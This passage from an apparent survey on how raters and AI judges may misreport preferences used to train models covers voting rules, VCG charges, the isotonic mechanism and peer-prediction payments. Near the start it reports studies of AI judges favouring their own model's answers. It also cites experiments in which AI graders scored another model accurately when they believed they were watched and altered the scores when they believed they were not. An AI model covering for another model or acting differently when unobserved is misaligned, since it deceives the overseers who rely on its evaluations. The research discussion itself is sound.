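The experiment also doesn't control for the effect of adding text. The baseline instruction was one short sentence, while the others added a paragraph headed "important context", and any added paragraph might change some verdicts. Instructions can have large effects even when they don't mention stakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a measure of judges' leniency fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. A fairer baseline would add an irrelevant paragraph of the same length.

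A judge can favour one side without meaning to, so a test of intent needs evidence that the judge changes its verdict to bring about a result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Explicit knowledge of who wrote the answers did not explain the difference, which suggests that the judges preferred a familiar kind of answer and were not trying to help themselves.

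Gupta and colleagues' results can't show whether the judge protects other models or becomes milder whenever an evaluation sounds important, because leniency would help the evaluated model under all three messages. Telling the judge that strict verdicts would save the model could help to distinguish these explanations, since a protective judge should then become stricter.

They also searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning for words connected with the messages and found none in 4,560 judgements. They take this to mean that inspecting the reasoning can't detect the bias. But the search terms included "production" and "consequence", words one would expect in discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have failed to capture the text properly.

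A judge that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching would be stronger evidence of intent, because an ordinary preference for certain answers would not depend on being watched. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song in which some AI graders appeared to score another model accurately when they thought people were monitoring them, and altered the scores when they thought people were not. The instructions did not mention protecting the other model.

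### How much of the evidence concerns paid preference labelling

None of these studies found paid labellers misreporting preferences used to train a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse labellers who want to steer the result, but present no data on how many do. The workers who lied on screening questions are the closest real case, but they misreported facts about themselves rather than their preferences.

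Experiments on training data usually use artificial corruption. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo rank 15 answers to one prompt and built a table of pairwise preferences from the ranking. Deleting 10% of the comparisons and corrupting another 10% badly distorted the recovered order. The corrupted entries were random numbers, so the result shows how sensitive the ranking is to bad data, but not what a strategic rater would do.

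Raters' motives for misreporting probably differ between settings. A contractor who labels answers for a fee usually has little reason to care which answer wins and may not know how the developer will combine the reports. Contractors are therefore more likely to misreport to earn easy pay or stay in good standing than to steer the result. Steering is the more obvious concern on a public leaderboard, where voters are unpaid and developers want a high rank. These are inferences from what people stand to gain, and estimating the rate of misreporting would require data.

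A randomised experiment could provide evidence of whether raters misreport when they gain from it. Two groups of raters would compare the same answers, with one group receiving a bonus if a particular model won. If honest choices split about evenly, detecting a shift of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 independent comparisons per group. The difference between the groups would measure how raters respond to that bonus, but raters with other incentives might behave differently.

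## Aggregation rules and charges that reduce the gain from misreporting

Raters who care about the result can gain by burying a rival under a Borda count or by exaggerating under an average. A strategyproof rule would remove the temptation, because under such a rule no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, severely limits what such rules can look like. It applies under three conditions:

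- Raters may hold any ranking of the alternatives.
- The rule picks one winner from the submitted rankings, without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win.

Under these conditions, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed rater's favourite always wins.

With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the alternative the rater likes less. Allowing chance adds few strategyproof rules. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single rater or chooses between two fixed alternatives. One such rule draws a rater at random and adopts that rater's favourite.

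For every other rule, the theorem guarantees that some rater could gain by misreporting in some situation. It does not show how often such situations arise, how large the gain is, or whether the rater would know enough to exploit them.

### Why the median resists exaggeration

A rule can be strategyproof without a dictator if raters' preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose five raters each name the best length for an answer, and their honest choices are 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500 words. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each rater has one ideal length and likes an answer less the further its length is from that ideal in either direction. The table shows what the rater who wants 300 words can achieve.

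| Length this rater reports | Median of the five | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (honest) | 200 | 250 |
| 550 | 200 | 300 |
| 100 | 150 | 210 |

Under the mean, the rater gets exactly 300 words by claiming to want 550. Under the median, any report above 200 gives the same result, and a report below 200 moves the result further from what the rater wants. Raters below the median can't gain by misreporting either, for the same reason, and the rater at the median already gets their ideal length.

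This protection disappears if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose the rater who wants 500 words would settle for 150 but dislikes anything in between. This rater gains by reporting 100, which moves the median from 200 to 150.

### What one rater can do to a reward model

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the median to RLHF, where raters compare answers instead of stating an ideal point. They describe each answer by d numerical features and assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. Each of k raters judges a fixed set of n pairs. The developer wants the system that maximizes raters' average reward, which economists call social welfare.

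A training method is ε-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than ε in expected reward by answering as though they had different weights, whatever the other raters do. With ε = 0, the method is strategyproof.

Simply maximising the average reward fails this test. In one of their examples, there are two raters and two possible answers:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
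| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 |
| Rater 1's true weights | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2's true weights | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 1's false weights | 1 | −1 |

With honest reports, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 3/4, so the system gives A, and rater 1 gets 1/2. If rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2, A's apparent total falls to 1/2. The system then gives B, and rater 1 gets 3/4 while rater 2 gets nothing.

Misreporting can harm the other raters much more than it benefits the rater who does it. Suppose four raters each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and a fifth puts a weight of 1 on a second feature and cares about nothing else. Answer A has 1 unit of accuracy and none of the other features. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of the second feature, and 1 unit of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the fifth rater claims to put a weight of 5 on the third feature, B wins by 5 to 4. The fifth rater gains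 0.01, while the raters' total reward falls from 4 to 0.01.

The fifth rater can make this claim by choosing more consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a weight of 5 on the third feature picks the answer with that feature 99% of the time, compared with 73% for a weight of 1. The developer could reduce the damage by capping the weight it accepts from any rater, but it would then also ignore some sincere strong preferences.

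*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines raters whose choices are deterministic, so they can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. In the paper's model, RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that holds a separate vote on each issue. If choices are still somewhat random, the gap from this rule shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. The result depends on the model's assumptions, since raters who rank deterministically can still manipulate a Borda count.

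### The cost of a complete guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or one fifth with five raters. The proof treats each answer as an alternative in an election, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

Suppose rater 1 values answer A at 1 and answer B at slightly less than 1, while the other four raters value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. A dictatorship by rater 1 picks A, for a total reward of about 1, although B would give almost 5. A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers does no better, because sometimes every rater dislikes both. The bound also applies to randomized methods.

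This bound gets worse as the number of raters grows. But it applies to the worst-case set of preferences, and a dictatorship would do little harm on a panel whose members mostly agree.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small gain from misreporting and restrict the situations the method has to handle. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

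1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, which shrinks as the rater judges more pairs.
3. Take one possible set of weights from each rater's region and find the median weight on each feature. Repeat this for every combination, to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate system by its expected reward under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
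5. Choose the system with the highest score.

The guarantee depends on the hyperrectangle assumption, that the system can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best system then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. With an odd number of raters, the median weight is positive if most raters' weights are. A majority vote between "more" and "less" therefore decides each feature, and a rater who already wants more gains nothing by exaggerating.

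Real answers often break this assumption. An answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible, so a system has to trade one off against the other. The size of the weights then matters again, so exaggeration can affect the result.

If the developer knew the weights that raters chose to report, the method would be exactly strategyproof under this assumption. With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors can give a weight near zero the wrong sign, which leaves some room for manipulation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

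gain from misreporting ≤ C κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant, and κ is large if the rater's pairs reveal little about some of the systems the method might choose. The bound halves if the rater judges about four times as many pairs. A rater can't change κ by lying, because κ depends on the pairs and not on the rater's choices.

The bound on lost welfare has two terms:

lost welfare ≤ C₁ √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

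The first term measures the difference between the median and the average, and falls as the panel grows. The second term measures estimation error and grows with the number of raters; its factor κ* describes how well the comparisons cover the best system. If the panel doubles, each rater must judge about four times as many pairs to keep the second term the same, or about eight times as many comparisons in total. The constants are unspecified, so it is hard to tell how many comparisons a real project would need.

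For the first term to vanish, preferences must also be roughly symmetric. In the earlier college-admissions example, the average weight on information about Pell Grants is +1.2, but the median is −1 because most users would rather not see it. Using the median therefore leaves the information out, while using the average includes it, no matter how many raters join the panel. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the panel grows, which is not true of skewed preferences like these.

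### Limiting a group to its share

A weaker aim is to let groups misreport but limit how much influence they can have. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, study systems that may give different answers with different probabilities. They group raters by their favourite answer and limit what each group can achieve:

probability of the group's favourite ≤ γw + (1 − γ)

Here w is the group's share of the population, and γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The limit must hold however the group misreports. This property is called population-bounded manipulability.

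The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1, a group that makes up 10% of raters can raise the probability of its favourite to at most 10%. With γ = 0.2, the same group could raise it to 82%. Even then, only a group containing every rater could make its favourite certain.

Standard RLHF fails this test for every value of γ if the developer trains the model only to maximise reward. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. The reward model scores A slightly higher, so the system always gives A, and a bare majority gets its way completely without misreporting its preferences. Kim and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a system that no rival can beat on average, has the same problem.

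A rule can satisfy this limit without being strategyproof. Suppose 30% of raters favour A, and honest reports give A a probability of 20%. If the group can raise that to 30% by lying, it gains from misreporting but stays within the limit for γ = 1. Kim and colleagues aim to prevent a group from becoming over-represented, whether or not its members are honest.

Choosing a rater at random and adopting their favourite answer meets the limit exactly. It is also strategyproof, because naming a false favourite can only reduce the chance of getting the real one. But the developer needs to know raters' favourites, and pooled pairwise comparisons may not reveal them. If half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though the favourites are A and C in the first population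 and B and C in the second.

Comparisons do rule out some group shares. If an answer loses to another answer 80% of the time, at most 20% of raters can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues use such constraints to find all the group shares consistent with the data, then choose probabilities close to those shares. They prove that their method satisfies the limit for some γ.

Proportional answers make more sense for questions of taste than for questions of fact. If 10% of raters favour a false answer, a proportional system gives it to one user in ten. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the system towards the answer that would win a majority vote against each alternative, but makes its output less proportional.

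### Charging for the effect of a report

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If raters can put a money value on each outcome, a team can choose the outcome with the highest total value and charge those whose reports changed it. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this idea between 1961 and 1973. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) charge, each party pays

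(the best total value the others could get without this party) − (the total value the others actually get)

Suppose the Legal, Marketing and Support departments share one fine-tuned chatbot, which can be formal or casual. A formal chatbot is worth $5,000 to Legal and nothing to the others. A casual one is worth $3,000 to Marketing, $1,000 to Support and nothing to Legal.

| Reports | Chatbot | Legal pays | Marketing pays | Support pays |
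|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Formal | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Marketing claims $6,000 | Casual | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Marketing and Support each claim $10,000 | Casual | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With honest reports, Legal pays $4,000 because without Legal, the others would have got a casual chatbot worth $4,000 to them. Marketing could get a casual chatbot by exaggerating, but it would pay $4,000 for something worth $3,000 to it. Because a department's report affects which chatbot wins, while its charge depends on what the others report, each department acting alone does best by reporting honestly.

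The last row shows that VCG charges protect against individual misreporting but not against collusion. If Marketing and Support exaggerate together, the chatbot would still be casual if either one were left out, so neither pays anything.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies such charges to groups that share a fine-tuned model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

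Without charges, almost every group has a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that places some value on every possible answer but prefers some to others can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer, which makes the trained model less likely to produce it. Their charge removes this gain. It uses the VCG formula but also counts the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

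For the common kinds of penalty, Sun and colleagues prove that any other charge that makes honesty optimal can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer could therefore pay raters a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. That would suit contractors, who expect to earn money and not to pay for influence.

The guarantee still holds approximately when the provider's reward model has small errors. If the model is never more than ε away from what a group of w members reported, the group can gain at most 2wε by lying. With 50 members, rewards between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.02, the gain is at most 2 units out of a possible 50.

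Calculating the charges takes a lot of compute, because the provider has to find out what model it would have trained without each group. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which keeps honest reporting optimal but can produce negative charges. The provider could also choose among versions of the model saved during the main run. This requires no extra training, but it weakens the guarantee that honest reporting is optimal, because a group's report affects which versions exist.

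Sun and colleagues tested the charges with Llama-2 7B, an open language model from Meta. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In a second task, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the source. The ratio of the groups' sizes was 3 to 7, 5 to 5 or 7 to 3. The researchers blended models trained for each goal and picked the best blend, rather than training a new model for every report.

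In the experiment, a group lied either by overstating its size or by submitting a reward model that exaggerated its differences from the other group. Both lies produced a model that the lying group valued more. With the charges, honesty gave the highest value after payment in every case tested. The results confirm that a group can gain by lying in a realistic system. They are weaker evidence for the charges, since the theory already guarantees that honesty is best when the provider picks the best of a fixed set of models. The "groups" were also reward models following set strategies, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to the charges.

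### Charges based on comparisons

VCG charges are calculated from values in money, which raters may be unable to state. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates these values from pairwise comparisons. Its example is an electricity grid where households are asked to change when they use heating or cooling. A household may not know the dollar cost of a colder living room, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

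The grid operator chooses informative pairs of schedules in advance, using the same determinant criterion as Dope. It estimates each household's costs from the choices that household makes, then picks the schedule with the lowest total cost. It pays households for the service they provide according to VCG, so each receives roughly what its participation saves the others.

With K comparisons per household and d features, the most a household can gain by lying is roughly proportional to d/√K. Landolt and colleagues also study repeated rounds, in which the operator alternates between asking questions and using what it has learned. The total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round approaches zero as T increases.

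Simulations tested the method on households that understated or overstated their costs. For comparison, the simulations also included a rule that pays each household its own estimated cost. The table shows one household's largest gain after 1,000 comparisons.

| False change to the household's cost weights | Largest gain when paid its own estimated cost | Largest gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
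| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Overstating costs is clearly profitable under the simpler rule and barely profitable under VCG. But 1,000 comparisons at 15 seconds each would take a household over four hours.

Landolt and colleagues also assume that the operator knows how decisive each household is, which comparisons alone can't reveal. If a household is twice as decisive as the operator believes, the operator will estimate its costs at twice their true level and pay the wrong amounts. This matters less for a reward model that only has to rank answers, because doubling one person's scores doesn't change that person's ranking.

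Landolt and colleagues point out that VCG payments may also fail to balance, so the operator could have to cover a shortfall.

### Letting authors rank their own papers

Conference authors care a great deal about the result of peer review, but they also know things about their papers that reviewers miss. In 2021, Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania proposed the isotonic mechanism, which uses this knowledge without letting authors set their own scores. It asks an author with several submissions to rank them from best to worst. It then finds the scores closest to the reviewers' that fit the author's order:

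minimise Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

Here yᵢ is the reviewers' score for the paper the author ranks in place i, and rᵢ is the adjusted score. Suppose the papers ranked first, second and third receive scores of 5, 7 and 4. The first two scores conflict with the author's order, so the mechanism replaces both with their average, giving 6, 6 and 4. If a conflict remains, the mechanism includes neighbouring papers' scores in the average until the scores fit the order.

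The total score never changes, so an author can't gain points overall by lying. A false ranking also tends to cause more averaging of scores. If reviewers correctly score three papers 7, 5 and 4, an author who ranks them honestly keeps those scores, while one who swaps the first two in the ranking gets 6, 6 and 4.

Honesty is optimal only for authors who prefer the spread-out scores. Su's proof assumes that the author's satisfaction is the sum of the same convex function of each paper's score, so an extra point is worth at least as much on a high-scoring paper as on a low-scoring one. For example, if satisfaction is the sum of squared scores, honesty gives 7² + 5² + 4² = 90 and lying gives 6² + 6² + 4² = 88. The proof also assumes that the author knows the true order and that reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper.

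An author who only wants papers accepted may not satisfy this condition. If the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, the honest author above gets one paper in and the liar gets two. With a fixed cutoff, the author's utility is not a convex function of the score, because points beyond the cutoff add nothing to it.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. Just after the submission deadline, they asked authors to rank their own papers and told them the rankings would not affect decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

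The authors' rankings predicted the reviewers' decisions. The conference accepted 37.8% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26.1% of those they ranked lowest. But the two groups' average review scores were close, at 4.80 and 4.50 on a ten-point scale. For 42.2% of authors, the paper they ranked lowest scored at least as high as the one they ranked highest.

To measure accuracy, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted the scores to fit the authors' rankings, and compared the results with the average score from each paper's other reviews. Many papers had several authors who might disagree, so the researchers tried three ways of combining rankings. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07. Averaging the scores produced by each author's ranking gave the largest reduction, but this method does not generally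 make honesty optimal, while the other two do under certain conditions. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023), which extends the mechanism to other kinds of score, also reports an improvement on the ICML 2023 data.

Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging rather than from what authors know. If an author's two papers are equally good, even a random order reduces the mean squared error by a quarter, because the mechanism averages the two scores whenever they conflict with the order, which cancels some of the reviewers' errors. Scores adjusted to random orders would be a better baseline than unadjusted scores. The test also used one review per paper, while ICML papers usually have three or four. Averaging several reviews already removes some of the noise, so the mechanism would probably help less in practice.

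The experiment tested accuracy but not resistance to lying, since authors had nothing to gain from a false ranking. When Su and colleagues asked whether authors would give the same ranking if it affected decisions, 59.4% said they probably would. The researchers list several motives for misreporting that the proof leaves out. An author may favour papers on which they are first author, a professor may favour the papers of a student who is looking for a job, and someone may rank a weak paper highly now and save a stronger one for the next conference.

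Su and colleagues therefore advise against using the adjusted scores to decide which papers to accept. They suggest using the scores to flag questionable recommendations for senior organisers and to decide which papers need another review. They also suggest using the rankings as a check on awards. The adjustment would benefit authors with many submissions most and those with only one not at all.

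The team repeated the experiment at ICML in 2024, when authors ranked 2,184 submissions, and in 2025, when it collected 3,749 rankings of 3,171 submissions. Su and colleagues propose a randomised experiment, in which only some authors' rankings affect decisions, to test whether authors lie when they have a reason to.

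## Paying raters by comparison with their peers

Strategyproof rules and VCG charges work on people who care about the result. A contractor who only wants the fee still has no reason to read carefully, so the developer has to use pay to motivate careful reading. Without an answer key, the developer can only check each report by comparing it with other reports.

Peer prediction pays each rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports. Most versions are designed to have a truthful equilibrium, in which honest reporting is each rater's best choice if the others are honest. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, under which honest reporting is best whatever the others report.

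### Why paying for agreement can reward the wrong answer

The simplest scheme pays two raters when their answers match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment schemes for unverifiable answers and traces this one to a computer game in which two players labelled the same image. The scheme pays people for guessing what others will say. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

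Paying raters for matching a peer can reward dishonest reports even on a yes-or-no question. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, and raters judge each answer correctly 80% of the time. An answer that a rater perceives as harmful has a 31% chance of being harmful, because harmless answers are much more common and some are misjudged. A second, honest rater has a 38.5% chance of calling the same answer harmful, so the first rater is more likely to match by saying "harmless".

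Dasgupta and Ghosh fixed this problem in 2013 by adding a penalty. The rater earns a bonus for matching a peer's verdict on the same answer and pays a penalty for matching a peer's verdict on a different answer. The table shows how the penalty changes the incentives of a rater who sees an answer as harmful.

| Report | Matches a peer on the same answer | Matches a peer on a different answer | Bonus minus penalty |
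|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 38.5% | 26% | +12.5 points |
| Harmless | 61.5% | 74% | −12.5 points |

If everyone always says "harmless", they match on both answers and earn nothing. As *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) explains, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium pays more than the truthful one if each question has a correct answer and every rater is right more than half the time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) develops a related payment under which honest raters earn strictly more than raters who ignore what they perceive.

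The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns money if it is more common than raters predicted. If 40% of raters choose B and the geometric average of the predictions was 30%, choosing B earns log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29 points. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly because those who prefer B tend to take their own preference as evidence that B is popular, so they expect others to underestimate its support. Lehmann points out that the original version needs many raters and that they can still earn at least as much by colluding as by answering honestly. The method also doubles the number of questions.

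### Scoring one comparison against two others

The penalty in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme works because the questions are interchangeable. Pairwise comparisons are not, because a preference for A over B and for B over C makes a preference for A over C more likely. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this dependence into a payment. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. The first rater receives

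payment = s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

Here s₁ is +1 if the first rater prefers A to B and −1 otherwise. The other two values are +1 if the second and third raters, respectively, prefer C, and −1 otherwise. The payment is therefore 2, 0 or −2.

A rater who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is good and B is bad. C should therefore do better against B than against A, so the second rater, who compares B with C, is more likely to choose C than the third, who compares A with C. Suppose raters order neighbouring items correctly 80% of the time and the best and worst of three items correctly 91% of the time. If the first rater perceives A as better, the second will choose C 61% of the time and the third 39%. The first rater's expected payment is then about +0.42 for an honest report and −0.42 for a false one.

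This reasoning depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Raters must also have no reason to favour any item before they look. Under these conditions, Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Always choosing the first item pays nothing. If all raters reverse every choice, they earn the same as honest raters.

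Each rater needs to judge only one pair, and no two raters need to judge the same pair. But the developer also needs the two related comparisons, which multiplies the number of comparisons by up to six. Chen, Feng and Yu consider this a small overhead because the factor doesn't grow with the number of items. For a team that pays people to read long answers, the extra comparisons could be the scheme's largest cost. In tests on people's sushi preferences and on data from the music site Last.fm, neither of which fully met the assumptions, the payments still favoured honest reports.

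### The Kendall tau mechanism

Many peer-prediction guarantees fail when raters perceive more than they report, as they often do. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) studies raters who perceive quality on a continuous scale but can only answer yes or no, so each needs a threshold for saying yes. Under several well-known payment rules, only certain thresholds are equilibria, and some of those are unstable, so raters could start with a sensible standard and drift away from it.

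A comparison has a natural threshold, which is whether one item seems better than the other. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen and colleagues use this to design a payment for whole rankings. With M items, a rater's score is

score = Σ [M(M−1)/2 − 2d(r, r′)]

where the sum runs over all the other raters, r is the rater's report, r′ is a peer's report, and d is the Kendall tau distance between them. This amounts to a point for every pair that the rater and a peer put in the same order, minus a point for every pair they put in opposite orders.

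On the five-rater panel from earlier sections, three raters report A, B, C, D and two report B, A, C, D. The table shows what one of those two raters could earn from different reports.

| Report | Score against each of the three A, B, C, D peers | Score against the B, A, C, D peer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D (honest) | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| B, C, D, A (burying A) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, C, D (copying the majority) | 6 | 4 | 22 |

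Burying A would make B win under a Borda count, but this rater would lose 16 points by doing it. Copying the majority, however, would have earned four more points than honesty. The mechanism guarantees that honesty is the best choice for a rater who knows only their own signal, not that it will turn out to be the best once the other reports are known. A platform therefore has to keep those reports hidden until everyone has submitted.

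The guarantee requires raters' signals to satisfy a condition that Chen and colleagues call Bayesian stochastic order consistency. It has three parts:

- Before looking, raters have no reason to expect any item to be better than another.
- A rater's errors follow the same pattern whichever item is in each position of the true order.
- If a signal puts two items in the correct order, the rater is more likely to receive it than the same signal with those two items swapped.

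The Mallows, Thurstone and Plackett-Luce models meet the condition when no item is favoured in advance, even if some raters are noisier than others. The third part can fail when errors are occasionally enormous. Chen and colleagues also prove that whenever it fails, there is some situation in which no fixed payment from a broad class makes honesty an equilibrium.

The first part may be harder to satisfy in practice. Suppose raters recognise that a leading model wrote A and a weak one wrote B, and know from experience that the leading model's answer is better 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic as in the example about harmful answers, a rater who perceives B as better should expect only 38.5% of peers to agree, and would earn more by reporting A. Hiding the models' names helps only if raters can't recognise their styles.

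*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and addresses a related problem, in which participants start with different expectations. It proves that honesty can remain approximately optimal if the pool is large and represents the range of expectations well. A lie designed to match one particular peer then becomes unattractive. Halving the gain from lying that the designer will tolerate requires slightly more than doubling the pool.

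### Why the whole distribution of payments improves

Under the condition, a rater who perceives B above A should expect a peer to agree more often than not. If both raters get a pair right 80% of the time, and the two items were equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An honest report then earns an average of 0.36 points on that pair, and a false one loses 0.36. The total score is a sum over pairs, so honest reporting gives the highest average total.

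A rater may still lie even when honesty earns the higher average score. Suppose a platform rehires only raters who score at least 8. If honesty always earned 5 points, while a certain lie earned 10 points half the time and −1 the other half, honesty would have the better average, but only the lie could get the rater rehired. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen under their mechanism. Whatever cutoff the platform sets, the honest report is at least as likely as any other to reach it, a property called first-order stochastic dominance.

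The proof uses bubble sort, which puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours. Take the rater who perceives B, A, C, D but plans to report B, C, D, A. Two swaps correct the report:

1. B, C, D, A becomes B, C, A, D.
2. B, C, A, D becomes B, A, C, D.

Each swap changes only one comparison, so the score changes by twice the difference between the number of peers who agree with the swap and the number who disagree. All four peers on the panel put A above both D and C, so the score rises from 2 to 10 after the first swap and to 18 after the second.

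A correction can lower the score if most peers disagree with it. The proof handles this by holding fixed everything about the peers' signals except how each one orders the two swapped items. It then compares, for example, the case where three of four peers agree with the correction and one disagrees with the case where one agrees and three disagree. Suppose the corrected report scores 14 in the first case and 10 in the second, while the uncorrected report scores 10 in the first and 14 in the second. The first case is at least as likely as the second, so the correction makes the higher score more likely. Every swap improves the distribution of scores in this way, so the honest report at the end has a better distribution than the false one at the start.

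The same approach works for top sets and tiers if the platform fixes their sizes in advance. For top sets, a rater's score against one peer is M times the number of items the two sets share, minus the product of the sets' sizes. If two raters each pick the best three of nine answers, they score 18 when all three picks match, 0 when one matches, and −9 when none do. Two random sets share one answer on average, so random picking earns an average of zero.

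### Simulations and the sushi test

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters ranking 30 items, with 600 trials under each of the Thurstone and Mallows models. They compared payments when everyone was honest, when everyone submitted a random ranking, and when one rater submitted a random ranking while the rest were honest. In both models, honest raters were more likely to reach any given level of payment. They also simulated a single rater misreporting in other ways. Reversing the honest ranking did worst, and partly shuffling it came closest to matching honesty. The simulated raters satisfied the proof's assumptions, so these results mainly confirm the theory.

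A harder test used the SUSHI dataset, in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Each trial drew 25 of these rankings and treated them as honest. The observed rankings generally earned more than random or altered ones, but this advantage did not hold at every level of payment. Nobody in the dataset received these payments, so the test can't show how people would respond to them.

People's tastes in sushi differ, which may explain why dominance failed. Suppose six of ten raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other four rank them D, C, B, A. An honest member of the smaller group scores −18 but would score +18 by copying the larger group. A random ranking would score zero on average, so the honest rater earns less than someone who doesn't read the answers. If raters have no idea which group is larger, honesty still looks like the best choice, because their own taste is some evidence of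 what most people like. But raters would soon learn from their payments which group is larger, and the smaller group would then have a reason to conform.

A payment should also distinguish careful raters from careless ones. Chen and colleagues measured how quickly a rater's expected payment falls as their signal gets noisier, relative to how much the payment varies by chance. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau mechanism did better on this measure than six other payments under the Thurstone model and two under the Mallows model. On the sushi data, making more random swaps in a person's ranking steadily reduced their average payment.

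### When raters agree without being honest

The guarantees so far assume that the other raters are honest. If all five members of the panel agree to report A, B, C, D without reading the items, each scores 24, while members of the honest panel score 18 or 20. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the items separately for each rater, and rephrasing them where possible, so that raters can't coordinate on labels or positions. They prove that raters then earn at least as much by being honest as by any strategy they could adopt together, and that only completely reversing their rankings earns the same.

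Complete reversal seems unlikely, because raters would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing. A few comparisons with obvious answers would also expose it.

Shared cues that have little to do with quality are a more serious problem, because shuffling doesn't remove them. Chen and colleagues give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. With language-model answers, length is an even easier cue. If raters judge quality correctly 70% of the time, two honest raters agree on 58% of pairs, while two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on all of them. Once most raters use length, anyone who reads the answers does more work and earns less. Raters who secretly use the same AI model to make their comparisons would also agree unusually often, and would earn more as a result.

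The mechanism also can't score a pair that only one rater has judged. When raters rank different subsets of the items, it compares each rater with one randomly chosen peer on the pairs they share. RLHF developers who collect one judgement per pair would have to pay for overlapping judgements or use the payment rule from *Carrot and Stick*.

### What it costs to pay for effort

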